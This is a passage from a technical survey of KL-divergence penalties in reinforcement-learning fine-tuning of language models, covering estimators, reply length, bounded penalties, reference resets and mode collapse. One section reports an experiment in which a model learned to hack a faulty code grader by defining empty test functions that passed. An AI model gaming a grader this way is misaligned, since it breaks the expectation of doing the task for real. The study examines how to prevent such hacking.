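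The same beta can restrain a policy by different amounts under two different divergences. Accuracy fell as beta rose in both arrangements, so part of the gap could be due to one penalty being effectively stronger. Comparing the policies at equal divergence from the reference would have separated the effect of penalty strength from that of the choice of divergence. Shah and colleagues also measured the reversed divergence and the randomness of the policies' output, but neither explained the difference in accuracy.

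A further experiment supports the gradient explanation. Putting K3 in both the reward and the loss supplies both parts of the product rule, and the two errors cancel:

$$(1 - u) + (u - 1 - \log u) = -\log u.$$

This gives the same multiplier as K1 in the reward. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen this way for 150 steps at a beta of 0.1, the model did better on every evaluation than it did with K3 in the loss. It also did better on the science questions than it did with K1 in the reward, though slightly worse on mathematics.

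Tang and Munos found a smaller effect in similar training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same mathematics problems at a beta of only 0.001 and plotted training reward against KL divergence. K3 in the loss and the correct gradient produced similar curves, while K1 in the loss led to the most divergence for a given reward. They think the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two directions of KL divergence were nearly equal.

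Tang and Munos found an obvious difference in a second experiment, where the two models started far apart. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one purely by minimising the KL divergence between them. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while K3 in the loss made little progress. An incorrect estimator may therefore do little harm in a short, cautious run but much more in a long one that takes the policy far from its reference.

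They also identified an error that occurs even when the estimator is correct. Many trainers calculate the penalty's gradient separately for each token, which ignores how an early token affects the divergence of later ones. The full gradient multiplies each token's $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$ by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the reply. In the imitation experiment, the full gradient reduced the divergence faster than the best token-by-token version. Ignoring the effect on later tokens could matter more in conversation, where one remark can move the exchange to a subject on which the policy and the reference differ widely.

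### Old samples and corrected estimators

Large training runs are often asynchronous, with some machines generating replies while others update the policy. The trainer therefore receives replies from an older version of the policy, which biases the gradients in all four arrangements.

Shah and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They let the generating copy lag by up to 5, 10 or 20 updates and set beta to 0.005. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a lag of 10. Using either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilised training that was otherwise unstable, but K1 in the loss and K3 in the reward did not. In evaluations of the mathematics model, K1 in the reward again did better than K3 in the loss. The KL penalty helped the policy learn from outdated replies in these runs, which is a use unrelated to flawed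 rewards.

DeepSeek kept K3 in the loss but corrected it. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the trainer multiplies K3 by $w = \pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the policy that generated the token. This reweights old samples to match the current policy. It also corrects the gradient, because $w$ itself depends on the policy's parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta (w K_3) = w\,(\nabla_\theta K_3 + K_3 \nabla_\theta \log \pi) = -w \log u \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi.$$

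When the policy has not changed since generating the text, $w$ equals 1, but its gradient still adds the product-rule term that the uncorrected version omits. For a token that has become 100 times less probable than under the reference, the multiplier changes from −99 to −4.6 times $w$, and $w$ is small if the token was much more probable when it was generated than it is now. DeepSeek reports that the correction gives stable convergence, while the uncorrected version causes noisy updates that gradually degrade the model's output, but it gives no numbers for the correction's separate effect. The correction is applied to each token separately, so it ignores how one token affects the divergence of later ones.

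DeepSeek also excludes some old replies from the update. It drops a reply if the reply scored below its group's average and the current policy has moved too far from the version that generated it. DeepSeek found that this prevented instability in some runs.

The TRL documentation's *Paper Index* shows how to turn on the DeepSeek correction. It suggests a beta of 0.001, taken from an earlier DeepSeek model because the V3.2 report does not specify one. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes another repair, which takes its value from K3 but its gradient from K2. nano-verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* documentation lists this as the option "k3+". K2's gradient is correct only for fresh samples, although its bias on old ones is usually smaller than that of K1 or K3.

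K2 also works better than K3 when the penalty is computed over whole replies instead of single tokens. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses K2 for diffusion language models, which generate many tokens in parallel and so have no simple token-by-token probabilities. If the reference gives a reply a log-probability 50 nats higher than the policy does, K3 is about $5 \times 10^{21}$, while K2 is 1,250.

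TRL's PPO trainer subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. It computes the penalty with K1 by default but also offers K3. Choosing K3 would seem to put it in the reward, the setup in which training collapsed in every run by Shah and colleagues.

### Reply length

Trainers must also choose whether to sum or average the KL estimates over a reply. None of these experiments isolated how this choice affects the penalty, so its effects are derived rather than measured.

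Summing the KL penalty over tokens can favour short replies. In the earlier example, the policy's slightly warmer tone adds 0.02 nats at every token, so a 100-token reply totals 2 nats and a 500-token reply totals 10. At a beta of 0.05, the default in TRL's PPO trainer, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.5. If both replies solve the person's problem and earn the same reward, the short one scores 0.4 higher after the penalty.

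In theory, the best policy has no such preference for shorter replies. Two replies with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model, whatever their lengths. The preference appears during training because a model can seldom change its tone in one reply without changing it in others. Once the tone has changed, the easiest way to reduce the penalty is to end replies sooner.

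Averaging the KL divergence over tokens allows filler to reduce the penalty. Suppose a 20-token reply has a total divergence of 10 nats, or 0.5 per token. If the policy adds 180 tokens of routine pleasantries to which it and the reference model assign equal probability, the total is still 10 nats but the average falls to 0.05. At a beta of 1, a trainer that subtracts the average from the reward would cut the penalty from 0.5 to 0.05, which would encourage padding. A limit on total divergence would avoid this problem.

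When the KL penalty is part of the reward, the policy can increase its reward by choosing a reply length that lowers the penalty. Putting the penalty in the loss removes this direct incentive to add filler, because the software treats the reply's length as fixed. The original GRPO also divides both the reward term and the KL term by the reply's length, so the balance between them at each token stays the same.

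That division causes a different bias, which Hugging Face describes in its GRPO documentation. A bad reply of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth as much correction per token as one of 100 tokens, so training discourages long bad replies less than short ones. Dividing by the total number of tokens in all the replies reduces this bias, and dividing by a constant, such as the maximum reply length, removes it.

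Length also affects how developers should read their monitoring charts. Hugging Face advises keeping the KL divergence between 0 and 10, but its accompanying example limits replies to 32 tokens, so the range does not apply to long conversations.

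## When does a KL penalty stop a model from learning?

A KL penalty stops a model from learning a better reply when that reply is so improbable under the reference model that the penalty for producing it exceeds the gain in reward. This can happen because most rewards have a maximum, while the log-ratio between the policy and the reference grows without limit as the reference probability of a useful token approaches zero. In some experiments on mathematics and coding, the penalty removed half or more of the gain from reinforcement learning. Many developers have responded by dropping the penalty, which causes other problems. There is less evidence from dialogue, where the reward usually comes from a learned model that the policy can exploit.

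### The price of a rare reply

Suppose a reply has a probability of 0.000001 under the reference, and every other reply earns the same, lower reward. The formula for the best policy multiplies the reply's odds by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is its extra reward. To reach a probability of 0.5, its odds must rise from 1 in 999,999 to even, so

$$\Delta r = \beta \log 999{,}999 \approx 13.8\,\beta.$$

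*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common beta for tasks with checkable answers and uses 1 as a stress test. The extra reward needed at each value is:

| Reference probability | Beta of 0.04 | Beta of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.18 | 4.6 |
| 1 in a million | 0.55 | 13.8 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1.11 | 27.6 |

If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, a correct answer that the reference model gives one time in a million can reach a probability of 0.5 only when beta is below about 0.072. At a beta of 1, the best policy would give that answer a probability of about 0.0000027, however long training continued.

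The log-ratios also add up over a reply. If a better method of reasoning depends on 20 tokens, each with a reference probability of 1 in 100, a policy that always uses the method diverges from the reference by about 92 nats. With a beta of 0.04, the penalty is then 3.7 if the trainer sums it over the reply, well above the reward of 1.

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which can offset some of the KL penalty's effect. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, the success scores about 10 standard deviations above the average, so the penalty is smaller relative to that score. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* measured how many groups containing a success a model needs to learn. Training with a beta of 1 and this division required about as many as training with no KL penalty and no division.

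Near the reference, the log-ratio is close to zero, so the KL penalty has little effect on the first steps towards a new reply. The penalty grows as the reply becomes more common, and progress levels off when the penalty balances the reward. Reward can also stay flat because the policy rarely produces a successful reply. If that reply has a one-in-a-million chance and the policy samples eight replies per problem, it will appear in about one group out of 125,000. Removing the penalty wouldn't help much in that case, because the policy would almost never be rewarded for the reply.

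### A penalty with a ceiling

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, replaced the ordinary penalty with one that has an upper limit. They compare the policy with a mixture of itself and the reference:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\alpha\,\pi(y) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The denominator is at least $\alpha\,\pi(y)$, so the log-ratio cannot exceed $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 0.22 nats when $\alpha$ is 0.8. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it one in a million, the ordinary log-ratio is 13.1 nats.

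They trained Qwen2.5 base models on the MATH collection of competition problems, with a beta of 0.04 for both penalties. A problem counted as solved if any of four attempts was correct. They also measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO:

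| Training method | MATH | TruthfulQA | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.410 | 0.489 | 0.102 |
| No penalty | 0.610 | 0.350 | 0.210 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 0.510 | 0.480 | 0.125 |
| Bounded penalty | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.132 |

The ordinary penalty halved the gain in mathematics and preserved nearly all of the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA. The bounded penalty preserved most of the gain and most of the accuracy. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the MATH score rose from 0.498 to 0.724 without a penalty, to 0.602 with the ordinary penalty and to 0.699 with the bounded penalty. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with two other training algorithms.

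The bounded penalty is also weaker than the ordinary penalty at the same beta, so part of its advantage may come from restraining the policy less. Testing the ordinary penalty at several lower values of beta would show whether the ceiling itself matters. Li and colleagues also tried several ceilings by varying $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 (the ordinary penalty) to 0.4 and then 0.8 increased the MATH score from 0.510 to 0.562 and then 0.600. At 0.9, the score fell to 0.592 and calibration worsened slightly.

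### Relaxing the penalty at critical tokens

A penalty can also vary from token to token. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied a case where a few tokens decide whether an answer is right. They taught a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step. Then they used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit addition, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

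The model usually failed by treating an eight-digit number as a seven-digit one, for example by closing a bracket where it should have copied another digit. Vassoyan and colleagues call the tokens at these points critical tokens. A mistake on one of these tokens made the answer wrong, and the pretrained model was much less certain about them than about the rest of its output.

They therefore multiplied each token's log-ratio by a measure of the reference model's certainty:

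$$\left(\frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}\right)^{k}.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the reference's prediction (how spread out its probabilities are), $H_{\max}$ is the largest possible entropy, and $k$ sets how quickly the penalty weakens as the reference becomes less certain. The paper uses $k = 150$. With 16 possible characters, a reference split evenly between two of them has a certainty of 0.75, so the penalty's weight is $0.75^{150}$, which is practically zero. At a certainty of 0.999, the weight is still 0.86.

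In the main comparison, the model learned eight-digit addition faster with this change. Under the ordinary penalty, its probability of choosing the right critical token often rose and then fell back to where it started, as expected when a penalty grows with each improvement. But in another test, averaged over nine random seeds, the advantage was small and the margins of error were large.

The main experiment used a KL weight of 5, which is very heavy relative to a reward of 1. By the formula for the best policy, that reward would multiply an answer's odds by only 1.22. A lighter ordinary penalty might have worked as well. The method also keeps the full penalty wherever the reference model is confidently wrong, a limitation that Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge.

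In conversation, a reference model is often uncertain because several wordings would work equally well. Weighting the KL penalty by the reference model's certainty would therefore relax it in many places where the choice hardly matters. The penalty would still discourage changes to a stock phrase that the reference model almost always uses, even if the designers wanted to remove that phrase.

### Strong and weak starting models

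Whether a KL penalty helps or hinders learning depends partly on how good the reference model is. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses this in a simplified setting, where a model must find a path through a network of points to a target. The model chooses the next point at each step and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the target by a valid path.

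They proved that where training with a KL penalty settles, each next step either has zero probability or has a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{step})\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p(\text{step})}{\beta}\right),$$

where $p$ is the chance that the step belongs to a valid path, given how the trained model continues. Since $p$ lies between 0 and 1, training can multiply the odds of one step over another by at most $\exp(1/\beta)$.

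If a model must choose between a step that always leads to the target and one that never does, a beta of 0.5 lets training multiply the odds of the good step by at most about 7.4. If the reference model chooses the good step 30% of the time, training can raise that to 76%. If the reference chooses it only 0.1% of the time, training can raise that to only 0.7%, so the penalty almost prevents the second model from learning while restraining the first only mildly.

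Wang and colleagues tested the theory by training a one-layer transformer on a random network of 100 points. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training problems but eventually found only one path for each. With a stronger penalty, it kept more alternative paths but got fewer training problems right. The penalty reduced overfitting but also limited how accurate the model could become on new problems.

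They suggest that differences in base models explain why some studies find the penalty helpful and others find it harmful. This fits the mathematics, but a one-layer model with a known set of valid paths is very different from a chatbot. Their theory also assumes that the next step depends only on the current point and the target, whereas a person's reply in conversation can depend on anything said earlier.

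### Too weak or too restrictive

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for a beta that would prevent damage without stopping progress. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty, until its validation accuracy peaked. They then continued training from that checkpoint with several values of beta, using the checkpoint as the new reference. The validation problems came from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with 32 answers sampled for each.

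Without a KL penalty, the training reward kept rising while validation accuracy fell. The policy was learning habits that worked on the training problems but failed elsewhere. It was not exploiting a flawed judge, since the reward came from checking final answers. Penalty coefficients (beta) of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 delayed the fall but did not prevent it. At a beta of 1, accuracy remained stable but stopped improving.

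Huang and colleagues attribute the failure of the lighter penalties to how KL divergence is measured. It rises sharply when the policy produces text that is improbable under the reference, but only slightly when the policy abandons text that the reference often produces. A policy that keeps one of five equally likely methods and drops the other four diverges by only 1.6 nats, which adds a penalty of 0.16 at a beta of 0.1. A beta of 1 limits this narrowing but also limits useful changes.

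The main runs used K3 in the loss, where its push against an overused token never exceeds beta, so an unbounded penalty cannot be the reason they stagnated. At a beta of 1, this push can still be about as strong as the push towards a reply that scores one standard deviation above its group's average. A bounded penalty can therefore also stall training if beta is large enough. Runs with K2, whose push has no limit, behaved similarly.

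They conclude that a passive penalty cannot provide both stability and improvement, but they tested no value between 0.1 and 1, and a narrow range of values in that gap could provide both. Their results show that finding such a range would take careful tuning, and that a value copied from another project might not work.

### Less hacking and less learning

A heavy KL penalty can prevent a model from learning an easy exploit of a flawed reward by preventing most other changes as well. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems with a deliberately faulty grader. The grader gave full marks to any reply that defined its own test function and ran it without an error, so an empty test function earned as much as a correct solution.

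They trained the model with a system prompt that described it as a programmer, and tested it with that prompt and three others. One of the others explicitly prohibited hacking. Averaging their results over the four prompts gives:

| Training method | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.5% | 0% |
| No penalty | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
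| KL penalty under the default prompt only | 44.2% | Below 0.1% |

With a KL weight of 0.05, the ordinary penalty eliminated hacking, and accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model under every prompt. Without the penalty, accuracy rose by only 0 to about 7 points depending on the prompt, with standard deviations of 2.4 to 6.3 points between runs. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that the penalty prevented hacking than that it prevented a large improvement.

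The last row in the table comes from applying the penalty differently. Zhao and colleagues rewarded the model for solving problems under the programmer prompt but penalised divergence only on replies it gave without a system prompt, again with a weight of 0.05. This left the model freer to change in the setting where it was learning, but hacking almost disappeared there too. They suggest that the penalty made the exploit rarer in every setting, so the policy seldom found it and training seldom reinforced it. If so, the method may work less well against an exploit the policy already uses often.

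In *Wrong the Same Way*, whose drop in accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821 was discussed earlier under penalty weights, a KL penalty with a beta of 0.3 instead stopped the model from unlearning mistakes. The model was a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, trained on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer.

The accuracy figures come from a version where each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. That answer was not accepted on the other 63 problems, and because all the problems shared parameters, training on those 63 made it less probable on every problem. Without a KL penalty, the average share of wrong answers among accepted ones fell from about 13% to 2.5%. With a penalty coefficient (beta) of 0.3, it stayed at about 13%.

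The formula for the best policy predicts this because it leaves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers unchanged. The penalty also limited progress on hard problems. At a beta of 0.3, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by about 28. If a problem's accepted answers start with a combined probability of 1%, they can reach only about 22%.

This example is tiny, and whether a KL penalty helps or hurts depends on the flaw in the reward. When the reward accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, some training settings without a penalty made that answer much more common. A penalty that preserves the model's original balance of answers would be useful in that case.

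### What removing the penalty gives up

The simplest response to stalling is to remove the penalty. DAPO did this, as did the teams behind the open models OLMo and GLM-4.5. The GLM-5 and Kimi K3 teams did the same in 2026, although the penalty remains common in learning from human feedback.

Without the penalty, the training objective no longer refers to the original model, so the policy can lose abilities that the reward doesn't measure, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) tested this by training a model on mathematics with betas of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, then measuring how well it still predicted 24 kinds of text from an earlier stage of its training. Higher nonzero betas reduced the deterioration in these predictions, but the penalty also caused a large loss in mathematical performance. Continuing to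 train on the earlier text alongside reinforcement learning avoided that loss and made the model better at predicting the text than it was at the start.

Li and colleagues found that training the 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics without a penalty lowered its score on SelfAware, a test that includes recognising unanswerable questions, from 0.372 to 0.249. With the ordinary penalty, the score was 0.351. A developer who looked only at mathematics scores would miss this decline, which matters more directly to chatbot users.

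Part of the damage came from how GRPO handles wrong answers. It lowers the probability of every token in them, including the tokens in correct steps. Li and colleagues trained one version only on answers that scored below their group's average. Its MATH score fell from 0.41 to 0.29 without a KL penalty, but was 0.40 with one. In this version, the penalty prevented a loss of ability in the subject the model was being trained on.

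Removing the penalty can also destabilise asynchronous training. Developers who remove it therefore need to restrain training in other ways, such as by limiting each update, and to test the model's abilities outside the training task.

### Resetting or refining the reference

Resetting the reference to the current policy lets the policy move far from its starting point in stages. Each reset returns the log-ratio to zero, so a reply that was rare under the old reference is no longer penalized if the policy has already learned it. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long training runs, combines a KL penalty with such resets.

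Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference model worked better than any fixed beta they tried. They also tested keeping the old reference and lowering beta after each round to match the theoretical effect of the resets. This worked better than a fixed beta but not as well as resetting. They think a reset helps by keeping the policy near the good region it has just found, while a lower beta only lets it move further from the original model.

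Resetting the reference removes the fixed limit on total change, because each reset allows further drift. If the policy has learned an exploit before a reset, the exploit becomes part of the reference, and the penalty then helps preserve it.

Huang and colleagues use the reference model as a source of examples instead of a penalty. They include one correct solution written by the reference in each group of attempts at a problem, to help the policy keep methods it might otherwise drop. They also train a mixture of the policy and the reference, which allows larger updates where the reference gives a token more probability.

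This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 37.1% to 43.0% after 200 more steps. Huang and colleagues chose checkpoints by their scores on those problems, so the 2025 problems are a fairer test. Accuracy on the 2025 problems rose from 15.2% to 18.1%. Resetting the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps worked better than never resetting it.

When the method started from a checkpoint whose accuracy had already fallen, the model recovered but ended well below the model that had started from the best checkpoint. A reset therefore works best before the policy deteriorates, so developers need a reliable test for when to reset. The method also needs extra sampling and skips problems for which the reference produces no correct solution, so it depends on the reference for the problems where a weak reference is a handicap.

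*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* uses the reference model to edit the policy's replies. The reference model is prompted to repeat each reply exactly if it is good, or to make small corrections if it isn't. The policy is then trained to produce the edited version, but only when that version earns a higher reward than the original. As the policy improves, fewer edits earn a higher reward, so the constraint weakens.

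On coding tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score across four benchmarks rose from 25.2% to 29.3% with DAPO and to 33.0% with the refiner. Training with the refiner took 48% longer. The same work includes one of the few direct comparisons on general chat prompts, in which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained on 179,000 prompts with a learned reward model. With an ordinary KL penalty at a beta of 0.01, the reward and the KL divergence both levelled off. Without any restraint, the reward rose and then collapsed. With the refiner, both reward and divergence kept rising.

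The rising reward and growing divergence in the dialogue experiment are hard to interpret because reward hacking produces the same pattern, and the only measure of quality was the reward used in training. The researchers also deliberately raised the learning rate until training with the default KL penalty began to collapse, and only then adjusted beta. The comparison shows how the methods behave when training is close to collapse, but it doesn't establish that the refiner produces better conversations.

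The trainer discards edits that lower the reward, so the refiner cannot correct faults that a flawed reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates flattery, for example, removing some flattery from a reply lowers its reward, and the edit is lost. The refiner can still correct broken text that the reward model also scores low.

### From mathematics to dialogue

The formula for the penalty on a rare reply is the same for any subject, but the benefit of letting the policy move further from the reference model differs between mathematics and dialogue. In mathematics, a program that checks final answers usually still gives useful rewards when the policy finds an unfamiliar method. In dialogue, a learned reward model becomes less reliable as replies become less like those it was trained on, so some of the learning that a penalty prevents would have been harmful.

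Ackermann and colleagues' results on mathematics fit this account, since the KL penalty mattered greatly when a language model judged the answers but hardly at all when a program checked them. This suggests that the penalty's effect depends more on the source of the reward than on the subject, and that training methods for tasks a program can check are a poor guide to training dialogue on a learned reward.

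A stronger penalty still has a drawback when the reward is learned. In a summarisation task, Ono and colleagues found that raising beta, the penalty's weight, kept the policy closer to the reference but made it explore less. Their method of reweighting replies reached a higher peak gold score at a moderate divergence.

At the small betas common in chat training, the KL penalty should rarely stop a model from learning to give a better single reply. Suppose the reference model asks a clarifying question once in 1,000 replies, and asking earns 0.5 more reward than not asking. The best policy then asks almost always at a beta of 0.02, but only 13% of the time at a beta of 0.1. Bounding the reward between 0 and 1 helps against extreme scores but makes it more likely that the penalty will stop learning. With that bound and a beta of 0.1, a reply that starts with a probability of one in a million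 can reach only about 2%.

A KL penalty is more likely to stop learning in long conversations because the divergence can build up over many turns while the reward arrives once. If a better way of helping people adds 2 nats per turn, twenty turns add 40 nats. At a beta of 0.04, the penalty summed over the conversation is 1.6, more than a final reward of 1 for solving the problem. Cohen and colleagues met the same difficulty when no fixed penalty worked for their simulated teacher. Lowering beta to 0.02 reduces the penalty to 0.8 and makes the better behaviour worthwhile, but also any exploit that adds 40 nats and earns the same reward.

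## Why do replies become alike even with a KL penalty?

Lowering beta gives a model more freedom to learn, but it can also make replies more alike. The KL penalty preserves the reference model's relative probabilities for equally rewarded replies, however uneven they are. When beta is small, slight differences in reward largely determine which replies the model gives. Both effects can produce mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few forms of reply even though others are just as good. In the open models that researchers have measured at each stage of training, however, most of the narrowing happened before reinforcement learning began.

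### The odds between two replies

In the formula for the best policy, dividing one reply's probability by another's cancels the total $Z(x)$ and leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose someone asks what to do at the weekend, and the reference model suggests a walk nine times as often as a museum. If both suggestions earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the walk stays nine times as probable at every beta. If the reward model instead scores the museum 0.5 higher and beta is 0.05, the odds shift toward the museum by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, making it about 2,400 times as probable as the walk.

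The two suggestions are equally probable only when beta is $0.5/\log 9$, or about 0.23. Above that value the familiar one is more probable, and below it the higher-scoring one is. With three or more good replies, there is usually no beta that makes them all equally probable.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that collapse is often the correct solution to the training objective, so better optimisation would not prevent it. It points out that at a beta of 0.001, a reward difference of only 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of more than $10^{43}$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) starts from the same optimum but concludes that the policy cannot collapse, because every reply keeps a nonzero probability. The two papers disagree about what counts as collapse. A person who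 had to ask 2,400 times before the model suggested the walk would not find its suggestions varied, even though the walk has a nonzero probability.

The claim that KL-regularized training is "designed to collapse" is weaker when rewards are equal, because the penalty then only preserves whatever narrowness the reference model already has. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this case by training Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either number. Under an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended with the model giving a single answer. In most of those runs the answer was 1, which the original model already preferred. In the rest it was evidently 2, which the odds formula can't explain, so chance during training must have mattered too.

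### Binary rewards

Chance matters most when the reward is binary, with 1 for a correct reply and 0 otherwise. Without a penalty, every policy that is always correct earns the maximum, even if it always gives the same reply. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified problem with several equally good actions and one bad one. They proved that two common algorithms, REINFORCE and GRPO, converge on a single good action without a KL penalty. Whichever good action training happens to reinforce comes up more often and so receives more reinforcement. Adding a KL penalty to REINFORCE keeps the probabilities of the good actions in their initial proportions to one another.

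*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that as beta approaches zero, the best policy under the KL penalty approaches the filtered model, which is the reference with its incorrect replies removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. Of all the policies that are always correct, the filtered model is the closest to the reference. If the reference is correct 10% of the time, the filtered model's KL divergence from it is $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats.

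A real model may be unable to match the filtered model, and a small beta then favours collapse. A model can easily memorise one correct reply, but spreading probability over many correct replies without ever making a mistake is much harder. Suppose the reference gives ten correct replies a probability of 5% each and is wrong the other half of the time. One trained policy uses all ten replies equally but is wrong 2% of the time. Another always gives the same correct reply. Their divergences from the reference are about 0.6 and 3.0 nats. The repetitive policy is only 2 percentage points more accurate, but it gets a higher penalised reward whenever beta is below about 0.008.

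The same work shows the effect with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The policy chooses each token using only the one before it, so it cannot represent the filtered model. The trained policy gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222 together at a beta of 0.2, and 97% to 000 alone at a beta of 0.1.

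Even a policy that could represent the filtered model collapsed when beta was small and training started from the reference model. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate beta greatly reduced the collapse, which suggests lowering beta in stages.

### Is reverse KL to blame?

Many researchers attribute collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. They call the ordinary divergence reverse KL, and swapping its two distributions gives forward KL. They blame reverse KL because it hardly penalises a policy for dropping good replies. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls reverse KL the root cause of collapse in training for reasoning.

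GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from fitting distributions too simple for the target. If a single bell curve has to match a target with two peaks, reverse KL puts it on one peak and forward KL stretches it over both. A more flexible distribution can match both peaks with either KL. If the target has only one peak, neither KL will add a second.

Reversing the direction of the KL penalty doesn't remove the problem either. Under a forward-KL penalty, two replies with equal rewards keep their relative odds from the reference model, so the walk would still be nine times as probable as the museum.

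Li and colleagues' derivation partly supports this view. They describe GRPO as matching a target that, in the limit, contains only the highest-scoring reply. Forward KL would lead to the same reply, so in their account, too, the target makes replies alike.

The direction of the KL penalty does matter when the model can't represent the target, as in the three-token example. There, the best policy under forward KL gave far more varied outputs than the reverse-KL policies, but only about 39% of them were correct, barely above the original 35%. Each reverse-KL policy almost always gave the same correct output. Language models are much more flexible than the toy model in this example, and nobody has established how closely they can match the filtered model in conversation.

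### Where models lose diversity

Developers usually train a chat model in several stages. They first use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate example replies. They then apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), a direct alignment algorithm with a built-in pull towards a reference model. Reinforcement learning often comes last.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through these stages. They sampled 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The Think version reasons in writing before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly.

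Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, studied the earlier OLMo 2 model with a different measure. They gave a second language model nine replies to a prompt and measured how badly it still predicted the tenth, with an adjustment so that random text would not count as diverse. As a percentage of the original model's diversity, the results were:

| Model and prompts | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
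|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| OLMo 2, general instructions | 68% | 59% | 58% |
| OLMo 2, prompts with many good answers | 77% | 65% | 63% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest drop in every row, though the percentages for the two families are not comparable because the measures differ. Khoriaty and colleagues describe the further drop from DPO as significant on both sets of prompts, but they report a p-value of 1.0 for general instructions, which contradicts this.

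The Olmo 3 results also suggest that the training examples affect diversity. The Think model learned from the outputs of only two other models. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on examples from more sources. It recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity, then lost much of that in DPO.

These measurements do not isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because Olmo 3's reinforcement learning did not use one. Versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the original model kept 93% of its diversity on average, but they were much less capable, with 50% to 61% accuracy on school mathematics compared with 93% for Think.

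The order of the training stages still matters for the penalty because the reference policy is usually the model that supervised fine-tuning produced. If fine-tuning has already turned an even choice into a 9-to-1 preference, the penalty preserves that preference.

### Wanted and unwanted narrowing

Some loss of diversity is an improvement, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect by comparing the diversity of all answers with the diversity of correct answers alone. Less than 10% of the loss remained among correct answers on one set of programming problems, compared with 57% to 64% in mathematics and 83% for instructions with checkable requirements, such as a specified format.

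Most conversation has no such check. In story writing, the Think and Instruct models beat the original model in more than 97% of comparisons by a language-model judge, but the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The Think model's wording became more varied, so a developer who counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that diversity had risen. On questions about contested values, the Think model's answers were 78% less diverse in meaning than the original model's.

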